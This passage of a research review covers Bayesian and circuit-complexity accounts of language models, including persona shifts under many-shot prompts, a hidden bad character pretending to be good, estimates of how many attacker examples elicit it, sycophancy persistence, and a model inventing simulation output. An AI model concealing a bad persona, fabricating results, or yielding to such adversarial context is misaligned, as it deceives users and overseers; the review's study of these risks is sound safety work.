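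*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different measure of diversity, based on low-dimensional subspaces. In a simplified model, and in experiments with transformers such as GPT-2, training on diverse tasks made it possible to generalise to regions that had zero probability density in training. But in studies that Goddard and colleagues review, transformers failed to generalise to other kinds of novelty, including functions orthogonal to all the trained ones and changes in how outputs depend on inputs.

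### What an ideal predictor does with strange input

Even an ideal Bayesian predictor may not become less certain when nothing in its training resembles the context. Its posterior compares the known sources only with each other, so the probability of the best one can approach 1 even if all of them fit badly. As the context grows, the posterior weight typically moves to the source with the smallest KL divergence from the true one.

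For example, the predictor that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 might be given a coin with a bias of 0.4. The divergence is 0.151 bits for 0.2 and 0.551 bits for 0.8, so the predictor settles on 0.2 and its regret stays at 0.151 bits per toss, however many tosses follow. When Feder and Urbanke gave such a coin to the transformer trained on those two biases, its regret after 256 tosses was 0.130. The transformer trained on all biases had a regret of 0.003.

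A fair coin is equally far from both biases, but the ideal predictor usually assigns much higher probability to one of them, and chance determines which. After 100 fair tosses, there is a 76% chance that the odds favour one bias over the other by at least 256 to 1.

If a language model worked like this, an agent in an unprecedented situation would act as it does in the nearest familiar one, and a monitor would get no warning from the agent's confidence. The agent would become cautious only if the nearest source were cautious, or if its prior included something as flexible as the coin that can have any bias.

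Because B is a weighted average, it never gives a token a higher probability than the highest that any source gives it in the same context. If every source in the family gives a harmful action after c a probability of at most one in a million, so does the ideal predictor. Safety work needs this kind of guarantee, but the premise is false for models trained on web text, which includes the words of criminals and fictional villains. Real networks can also exceed the bound. The transformers of Goddard and colleagues gave answers that no function they were trained on would give, which was useful in that case but would not always be.

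Even for two coins, the theory predicts the transformer's behaviour less accurately on unfamiliar input. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the transformer's regret differed from the ideal predictor's by up to 0.17 bits. The transformer adapted faster than the theory predicted at that point, but other departures from the theory may not be improvements.

### Why nobody can make the forecast for web text

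All of Feder and Urbanke's forecasts required the exact family of sources and the exact prior, which they knew because they had designed the data. For a language model, they suggest by analogy that a long prompt will not remove the extra loss on text from outside the training family, and that the model will adapt to a change of topic or style only as fast as a predictor that expects no changes. They don't quantify either effect. They also expect the correspondence to fail when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because there is then no ideal predictor of this kind to approximate.

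Web text is such a collection. Authors copy and answer each other, developers filter and reweight the documents, and nobody can list the sources or say how often each occurs.

Calling a model Bayesian rules out nothing unless a family of sources is specified in advance, because any distribution over texts is the posterior predictive distribution of some family, if only the trivial one whose single source is that distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues make the related point that whether in-context learning is Bayesian, which is disputed, depends on the assumed prior, since the generalising predictor is optimal for the broader distribution but not for the trained tasks. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing for consistency, and have found violations in large language models.

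Most models in use in 2026 have gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so there is no reason to expect their predictions to match the posterior predictive distribution of the pretraining data, even if someone could calculate it.

Researchers could instead try to recover the prior from the model's own output. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, do this for small transformers. For a coin model, they sample a long continuation of a prompt, record the share of ones in the whole sequence, and repeat this many times. The distribution of these shares estimates the model's posterior over the coin's bias, or its prior if the prompt is empty. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, the estimate closely matched the exact posterior.

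Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to a regression model trained on eight functions. It recovered the memorising posterior on prompts from those functions, but on prompts from new functions, where a safety forecast would need it, the result matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. They could not determine whether the model had departed from both or the method's assumptions had failed, and they do not know whether the method would work on large language models.

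## Shifts of character within a conversation

Researchers cannot list all the sources of web text, but they can study one property of a source at a time. One that matters for safety is who is speaking. A chatbot may begin a conversation as a helpful assistant and end it as a different character, for instance after a user fills the prompt with dialogues in which the assistant behaves badly. If such changes followed Bayes' rule, developers could forecast how much bad context would change a model's character.

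### Characters as hidden sources

The pseudonymous writer janus popularised this way of thinking in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. The essay argues that a network trained to predict text simulates the processes that produce text, and that any goals we see in its output belong to the characters it simulates.

Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* expresses the idea as the posterior predictive distribution again, with characters and their situations as the sources. The text so far determines each character's probability, and the prediction averages over what each would write next. These probabilities can change abruptly. Suppose a hostile character replies curtly half of the time and a helpful one only 1% of the time. Each curt reply then multiplies the odds of the hostile character by 50. If those odds start at 1 to 999, they are about 1 to 20 after one curt reply and 2.5 to 1 after two.

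Like any Bayesian account, the equation rules out nothing until someone specifies the sources, which here are the characters. If a model sometimes continues a report of 100 coin tosses with all heads, we can say that it gives some probability to both a fair coin and a two-headed one, or that it is simulating a single very odd coin. Nardo concludes that without a principled way to choose, the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

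### The number of examples needed

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, avoid this problem by fixing two alternatives in advance: a target persona and everything else. Their five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, then asked it whether a similar statement was something it would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model that agreed with everything would not have matched the persona.

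In some runs they also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, much as Maar and colleagues steered rhymes. The vector was m times the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

Their formula gives the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the next answer fits the persona:

log odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

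Here b is the starting value, N is the number of examples, a is the strength of steering, and γ is the strength of the examples. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior and the examples as evidence.

Suppose the log odds are −6 + 0.75 · √N, where N is the number of examples. The odds are then even at 64 examples. If steering adds 1.5 to the log odds, the odds are even at 36 examples.

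| Examples | Chance of the persona's answer | Chance with steering of +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 36 | 18% | 50% |
| 64 | 50% | 82% |
| 100 | 82% | 95% |

A developer who tested this model with 16 examples would see little reason to worry. Steering of −1.5 would help only by raising the number of examples needed from 64 to 100.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each persona and then predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. They also predicted the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. They ran checks on two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In phi-4-mini, however, steering had no clear effect, and in general the pattern did not hold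 under very strong steering.

The formula would be wrong if steering shifted the log odds by 1.5 without examples but by only 0.2 after fifty examples. Llama had also gone through post-training, so the theory of pretraining did not guarantee that the formula would work.

However, it cannot forecast a persona that nobody has measured, because its constants have to be fitted again for every persona and model. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does as an agent. The same kind of curve described a task in which Bigelow and colleagues swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. That task involves no character, so a good fit does not show that the model has inferred one.

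### Whether a hidden bad character must take over

An assistant that has behaved well so far could be a good character or a bad one that is pretending. A good character never behaves badly, so a single bad act shows that the character is bad, whereas no amount of good behaviour fully rules out a bad one. Nardo conjectured from this asymmetry that bad characters are absorbing sets, meaning that the model eventually takes one on and then never leaves it.

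*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* includes a toy model that lets us test the argument. Each token is either friendly or unfriendly. The good character always writes friendly tokens. The bad character starts out writing friendly tokens too, but at each one it has some chance of switching permanently to unfriendly tokens. The model predicts by applying Bayes' rule to the tokens in its context window. Nardo gives the bad character a prior probability of 0.1 and a 10% chance per token of switching. The calculations below use 0.01 and 1%.

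If the model conditions on the entire conversation, the probability that it ever turns unfriendly is 0.01. Sampling one token at a time from a mixture of two characters gives every text the same probability as choosing one character at the start and having it write everything. The bad character is chosen 1% of the time, and otherwise the text stays friendly forever. As friendly tokens accumulate, the bad character's probability keeps falling, from 1% at the start to 0.37% after 100 tokens.

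Deleting old tokens makes the switch to the bad character inevitable. The asymmetry between the characters is not enough to do this by itself. With a window of 100 tokens, the probability of the bad character can never fall below 0.37%, because the window never holds more than 100 friendly tokens. At that probability, each new token has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being unfriendly, so the model is certain to switch eventually. After that, the window always contains an unfriendly token, so the model cannot switch back.

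The average number of tokens before the model turns bad depends heavily on the length of the context window and on how long the bad character tends to wait before acting badly. The table gives these averages, counted from when the window is full.

| Window (tokens) | Bad character reveals itself at 1% of tokens | Bad character reveals itself once in 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27,000 | 26 million |
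| 2,048 | 9 × 10¹² | 26 million |
| 256,000 | about 10¹¹²¹ | 69 million |

Generating 9 × 10¹² tokens at a thousand tokens per second would take well over two centuries. A very patient character is more worrying, because even a long window contains little evidence against it, but 69 million tokens is still far longer than almost any conversation.

In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that deletion matters in practice, since users rarely fill a long window. Another commenter, Robert_AIZI, pointed out that software can keep the start of the prompt while it deletes later text. If an instruction at the start makes the bad character impossible, the model stays friendly forever. Tomek Korbak objected that softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a model can always switch back from the bad character. Nardo replied that states can be exactly absorbing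 at temperature 0. This is true, but at that temperature the toy model would never turn unfriendly by itself, because the friendly token stays more probable until an unfriendly token appears.

Real conversations also give little support to the idea that bad behaviour is absorbing. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with three open models, asking series of related questions and recording whether each answer was a refusal, a hallucination or sycophantic. They then fitted a two-state Markov chain to each behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other answer. In such a chain, the influence of a single refusal would fade quickly, with the 57-point gap shrinking to 6 points after five turns.

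Sycophancy was less persistent. When users suggested wrong answers, a sycophantic reply was followed by another only 25% of the time, while a non-sycophantic reply was followed by another 89% of the time. This is the opposite of what the absorbing-character argument implies, although sycophancy is much milder than the villainy Nardo had in mind. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

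The figures may overstate the effect of history. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to get similar treatment even from a model that ignores everything said before. The persistence faded when they shuffled the questions, as we would expect whether it came from the history or from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

### Context chosen by someone else

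The toy model's limit of 1% applies only while the model writes all the text. If a user pastes in an unfriendly token, the bad character takes over at once. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under assumptions about how the model combines good and bad behaviour, they showed that if training leaves a bad kind of behaviour with any positive weight, a suitable context can bring it back.

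Reducing a bad character's weight gives surprisingly little protection if the assumptions hold. Suppose training has cut that weight to one in a billion, and each sentence of an attacker's prompt provides 2 nats of evidence for the character. Eleven sentences are then enough to make it the more probable one. If evidence accumulates as slowly as in the case above, with log odds that grow by 0.75 · √N, the attacker needs about 760 examples, which still fit easily into a modern context window.

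The crucial assumption is that bad behaviour comes from a lasting component of the model, so that bad text in the context is evidence that more will follow. Softmax does not guarantee this. A model could, for example, give a harmful reply with probability one in a billion at every turn, whatever the context. Every harmful conversation would then have a positive probability, but no prompt would make the next harmful reply more likely. Post-training could in principle bring a model closer to this by teaching it to disregard bad examples. This differs from lowering the weight of a bad character, which leaves the character's response to evidence unchanged.

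The results on Llama suggest that ordinary post-training had not removed the kind of response to context that the theorem assumes, at least for answers to questionnaires. The theorem cannot settle whether developers have removed it from the strongest models of 2026, because it assumes the response is present. It also does not apply to a whole deployed system in which a separate filter blocks harmful replies.

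### Tests of coherent updating

If a coherent Bayesian predictor generates all the text from its own probabilities, it is unlikely to shift into a character that starts with little weight, a guarantee that would matter for safety. The weight of each possible character goes up and down during generation, but its expected value at the next step always equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. By a standard inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at w has a probability of at most w/v of ever reaching a higher level v. A bad character that starts with a weight of 1% therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, however much text the model generates.

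The guarantee requires full memory, no outside text and sampling at temperature 1, so greedy decoding is enough to break it. After a single 1, the predictor for a coin of any bias gives another 1 a probability of 2/3. If the next toss is sampled at temperature 1, this probability rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so on average it stays at 2/3. Under greedy decoding, the predictor always writes 1 and treats each 1 it writes as evidence about the coin. The probability therefore rises to 3/4, then 4/5, and so on towards 1.

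The model must also update coherently, which researchers can test without knowing its prior. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, a Bayesian's forecast for the next outcome is a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial in which results are available for 50 of 100 patients. If a language model invents results for other patients, its forecast for the next real patient should stay the same on average. If the forecast shifts in a predictable direction, the model is not updating coherently, because the invented results contain no new evidence.

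Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, the results of random draws and had them generate more. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed the tests when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms.

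The results rule out the simple account in which the model treats the data as independent draws and learns their distribution by Bayes' rule. They do not rule out every Bayesian predictor. A model might have inferred that a person was making up the tosses, in which case their order would carry information and its forecasts could justifiably drift. Long runs are also a harsh test, since even a small chance of error at each step adds up.

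In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for coherence but not sufficient. A program that repeats one of its earlier answers at random would pass this test, because the expected share of each answer never changes. The later stability might therefore come from copying, which also causes repetition loops.

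Reasoning in text can introduce its own drift. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to rate how strongly a model believed something at the start and end of its reasoning, then tested whether the starting belief predicted the change. For a Bayesian, the slope of the change against the starting belief should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, the average change would be 0.05 higher on questions where the model starts at 0.9 than on questions where it starts at 0.4.

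He and colleagues found that models commonly moved further towards the view they started with on forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. Stronger movement of this kind, measured as a larger slope, went with less accurate forecasts. Random errors in the judge's first rating of a model's view would push the measured slope below zero, so they cannot explain the positive slopes. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

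More recent models can apply Bayes' rule well when asked to. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over invented classes of proteins, the probabilities of each experimental result, and up to six results. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from correct, and by the end they put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the best open models came very close to the exact answer. On a harder version that needed numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it had not run, but it matched the ideal once it could execute code.

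A model's stated beliefs may be inconsistent between conversations. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. Filbry and colleagues tested rules of this kind in 30 scenarios. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of the 30.

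A model can write out a calculation with Bayes' rule and still have incoherent next-token probabilities, just as a student can solve a problem with the rule without revising every opinion that way. None of these tests measured whether the weight of a bad character drifts as a model writes. But the violations are common enough that we can't safely assume the limit of w/v holds for any deployed model.

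### Why a fitted curve can still work

Bigelow and colleagues predicted Llama's answers very accurately, and Kim and colleagues found that a model from the same family updates incoherently. The results are compatible because a curve can summarise how a model responds to one kind of context without showing whether its predictions in different contexts are consistent with each other.

Part of the agreement comes from the softmax formula. If a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the log odds are the difference between the two scores, divided by the temperature. Anything that raises this difference steadily will produce an S-shaped curve of probabilities, whether or not the model is revising a belief. Adding a vector to the activations could easily have this effect. The more informative findings are that the effects of steering and examples are additive, and that the effect of examples follows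 a power of N.

Averaging can also hide incoherence. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses. Suppose the curve predicts that 64 examples lead to the persona's answer 50% of the time. A model that gives this answer 90% of the time when the examples are in one order and 10% in another matches the prediction on average, but a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would ignore their order. Filbry and colleagues cite Chlon and colleagues, who describe language models as Bayesian only on average over such orderings. An attacker can choose the most effective order, so the average number of examples needed is not a safe limit.

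The fitted model is not strictly Bayesian either. It equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona, which implies that the persona always gives that answer and the alternative never does. A coherent Bayesian who believed this and took the examples at face value would need only one example to settle the question, but Llama needed many. With only two fixed alternatives and independent examples, evidence should also grow in proportion to N, but Bigelow and colleagues made it grow more slowly because earlier experiments had found slower growth.

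Models with different beliefs can also make good choices. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it has to infer from earlier choices. It may recommend the cheapest flight whether it thinks the user probably cares about price or is nearly certain of it. A version of Gemma-2 9B fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time, and one fine-tuned on users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read the models' beliefs about preferences from their activations. How close these beliefs were to the ideal Bayesian's did not predict how close the models' choice probabilities were to the Bayesian's.

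The gap between a good fit and coherence matters most when a model reads its own output. A model could have log-odds of giving a persona's answer that follow −6 + 0.75 · √N exactly when all N examples match the persona, but ignore any answer that doesn't match. A researcher who tested it only with matching examples would find a perfect fit. After 64 matching examples, the model gives the persona's answer with probability 50%. If it then answers a question itself, that probability rises to 51.2% when the answer matches and stays at 50% otherwise, for an average of 50.6%. Because the probability never falls, the model would end up as the persona in a long enough conversation with itself.

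## What a single forward pass can compute

The Bayesian accounts depend on what a model has learned, so their predictions can fail where training turned out differently than the theory assumes. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, gives results about a model's expressivity, the set of functions that some setting of its weights can compute. If no setting of the weights computes a function, no training data or prompt can make a forward pass compute it. Such a limit would hold even on inputs that nobody has tested.

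### Circuits

A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long a computation takes with enough parallel processors.

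A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Complexity theorists usually require the size to be polynomial, which means at most nᶜ for some constant c once n is large. They also require a simple program that generates the circuit for each n. Without that requirement, a family could have the right answer for each length built in, even for problems that no program can decide.

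| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Is any input bit 1? |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | multiplying or sorting numbers |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | following any machine with finitely many states |
| P | no limit | any program that runs in polynomial time | solving linear equations |

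Each class contains the one above it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute whether most of their input bits are 1. Most researchers believe that TC0, NC1 and P also all differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 and P might be the same class.

### Why a transformer is a shallow circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that, for a text of n tokens, each vector has at most c · log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. This is enough to record a position in the text, which takes 20 bits for a million tokens, but not to store the whole text.

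The proof replaces each operation in the forward pass with a small circuit. Most operations, such as matching a query with a key, take only one or two vectors as input. An input of c · log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a circuit can contain a lookup table with one AND gate for each value. The circuit also has NOT gates before the table and OR gates after it, so its depth is three and its size is polynomial, whatever function the network computes.

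Attention also adds up n numbers, one per position, and these have too many combinations for a table. Majority gates can count, however, and circuits built from them can add n short numbers in some constant depth D. A layer then takes three tables and two additions, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D) · L

The text length n does not appear in this formula. If D were 10, a transformer with GPT-3's 96 layers would become a circuit of depth 2,787 for texts of any length. The proof does not use the weights' values, so it covers every model that training could produce.

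### Other assumptions, and Turing completeness

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16. If the precision stays constant as texts get longer, an attention weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the model can no longer average over all n tokens. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, a forward pass is then limited to AC0. The same limit applies, at any precision, to "hard" attention, which copies from the single best match instead of averaging. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the TC0 bound to precision far beyond practical use.

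Older papers proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. These proofs are consistent with the TC0 bound because they cover the whole sampling loop, in which the model can generate as many tokens as it needs before it answers, while the bound covers a single pass. Many of them also assume unlimited precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that requires only ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision, but it still assumes unlimited text. A deployed model with a finite window and no outside storage has finitely many states, so it is not Turing-complete in the strict sense.

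### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a task beyond TC0 is tracking five objects as they change places. Suppose people A to E occupy rooms 1 to 5, written ABCDE. If the people in rooms 1 and 2 swap, and then those in rooms 2 and 3, the result is BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. A model that only counts how often each swap occurs therefore can't determine who is in which room.

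TC0 circuits can track four objects through a sequence of permutations using a fixed number of counting stages, even though the order of the permutations matters. Tracking five objects cannot be divided into such stages. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple conversion turns any NC1 problem into this one. TC0 circuits for tracking five objects would therefore give TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision cannot track five objects through sequences of every length.

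*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives more familiar examples of this kind of task, such as predicting the result of a program that keeps updating its variables or following a chess game in certain notations.

Barrington's theorem alone would allow a transformer that fails on only one sequence in a billion. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a later result to rule this out. The inputs are sequences of random permutations, drawn from the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. As the sequences get longer, the accuracy of any constant-depth circuit family falls towards 1/60, the accuracy of random guessing. This result too requires TC0 and NC1 to differ, since otherwise some constant-depth circuits would solve the task exactly.

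### What written steps add

A model that can write before it answers can solve this by writing down the new arrangement after each swap. Each forward pass then has to apply only one swap to the latest arrangement.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. After reading an input of n tokens, the transformer writes the machine's successive states. At each step, it reads the current state from the latest token, attention finds the next input symbol by matching positions, and the feed-forward part looks up the next state. This takes n + 1 generated tokens.

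The same paper shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. Attention recovers the content of any tape cell by finding the latest token that recorded a write to that cell. The table gives the resulting limits for logarithmic precision.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
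|---|---|
| none | at most TC0 |
| proportional to log n | at most TC0 |
| proportional to n | all regular languages and more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| polynomial in n | exactly P |

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for logarithmically many tokens was slightly looser, allowing any problem that a program can solve with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues tightened it to TC0 in 2024, and *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates their theorem. So few tokens add little under greedy decoding because, with a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V) possible texts of log₂ n tokens, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can try all of them at once, check which one the model would have written, and read off the answer.

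Zhou and colleagues prove the same TC0 bound for diffusion models that fill in small blocks and never change a filled-in token. Models that can keep rewriting their tokens can reach NC1, even with only a constant number of tokens to rewrite.

The positive results in the table hold for idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages equally over the best matches and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector. They also warn that a transformer might not learn to use its written steps well, even if it is capable of doing so.

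### Finite windows

The TC0 bound is asymptotic. It implies that a transformer given a problem outside TC0 must fail at some input length, but it doesn't identify that length for a particular model. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when inputs are short.

The circuits that the proof calls "small" can be very large. Suppose a model's vectors each contain 10,000 numbers of 16 bits. The proof's lookup table for one vector then has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶⁵. A table that large could also list the answer for every possible sequence of 23,000 permutations of five objects, so for such a model the proof doesn't rule out any computation on sequences up to that length. Real networks contain no such tables and are much weaker than these circuits, but the theorem doesn't measure how much weaker.

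Depth that grows like log n is enough to track a sequence of n permutations. A transformer can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight permutations take three levels, and a million take 20. If each level needed two layers, a transformer could handle a million permutations with 40 layers, fewer than half of GPT-3's 96. So the TC0 bound does not prevent a large model from tracking five objects through its entire context window in a single pass.

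Trained networks fall well short of this. He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to output the running arrangement at every position without writing anything first. Networks with two, four and eight layers stayed correct for about 8, 30 and 110 permutations. If the networks were combining permutations in pairs, doubling the number of layers would square the reach, from 8 to 64 to about 4,000. A single pass has a limited reach, as the theory suggests, but one has to measure how far it extends.

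### What models can represent and what they learn

Training can also fail to find solutions that a single forward pass could compute. In the same experiments, He, Fan and colleagues tested another task with 60 states, which TC0 circuits can solve completely. At length 128, the transformers without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right, because training had not found the shallow solution.

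He, Fan and colleagues found a similar case when they tested written steps. Transformers that wrote the arrangement after every permutation were always right at lengths up to 128. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the level of guessing. But models trained to write only some of the arrangements, such as every second one, also did no better than guessing. The theory does not predict this failure, because writing every second arrangement still takes a number of tokens proportional to n, and a four-layer network can combine far more than two permutations in one pass. These models probably failed to learn the larger steps.

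In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) separated the two kinds of failure by testing four kinds of update to a program's variables. They proved that a forward pass can handle the first three at every length, assuming logarithmic precision and attention that averages over the best matches. They also trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models Sol and Luna on much longer sequences.

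| Update | Example | Within TC0? | Small transformers, at training lengths | Commercial models, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | yes | learned | good |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | yes | learned | good |
| Changed by its own value | x = x + 5 | yes | learned | fell to chance |
| Swapped | x, y = y, x | only if TC0 = NC1 | not fully learned | fell to chance |

The commercial models' performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The bound cannot explain their failure on the third kind of update, because that kind is within TC0. It also doesn't strictly apply to the fourth, because these models can reason in text before answering.

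A model may not learn every computation it can represent. Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which pass a state from one token to the next and can in principle track any finite set of states in one pass. Petty and colleagues found that small networks with such layers learned the swapping task perfectly at training lengths. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that a recurrent network learned to track five objects permuted by a program, while a transformer did not. Yet Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with such layers, performed at chance on swaps of every length after ordinary pretraining. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) also reports a clear gap between what another family of recurrent models can represent and what they learn.

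A model can fail even on very short inputs. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two permutations of five objects. Without written reasoning, the model usually copied the second permutation as its answer, and it got 3 of 100 right, compared with 96 when it wrote out the steps. No theorem about circuits rules out combining two permutations, so the failure must come from what the model had learned.

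He, Fan and colleagues overstate how strongly their tests of larger models support the theory. Without their reasoning, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters named the right arrangement at most 3% of the time, even for four permutations. They did equally badly on two tasks that are within TC0. Erasing the reasoning also reduced several models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. But nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on those problems, so no result on them could have contradicted the theorem.

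Some results guarantee what transformers will learn, but only for very small networks. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that ordinary gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations by writing out intermediate steps, so training can find a solution to an NC1-complete task. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Their one-layer model has to follow a chain of links to its end, and it learns to write out each link if enough training examples start near the end. Without these easy examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. How far a learned procedure extends to longer inputs is a separate problem.

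### Models that write before they answer

Lee also gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, and told them not to run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps. GPT-6.2 Sol and a Gemini 4 model solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. (An answer that nobody had moved would have been right for one document, where everyone happened to end up in their original room.)

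Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this linear growth is enough for such a task, but not that it is necessary. Long reasoning can also cause failures. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap document before giving an answer.

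A limit on output also explains some of the failures on Petty and colleagues' benchmark. When Lee reran part of it with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 long problems with updates like x = x + 5 and ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol seldom ran out but solved only one. With four times the limit and more reasoning effort, it solved four. When it could write and run a program, it solved 25.

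These results count against a claim in Guo's doctoral thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). Guo argues that a transformer's architecture fixes the number of reasoning steps beyond which accuracy collapses, whatever the training, and estimates that number at between 19 and 31 for twelve models. A general ceiling near 30 steps is hard to reconcile with three models that each tracked 1,000 swaps without an error in the final answer. However, Guo's tasks differ from Lee's, since some require a model to find a sequence of swaps rather than follow one, and Guo and colleagues treat their values for reasoning models as lower bounds because they tested those models at medium effort.

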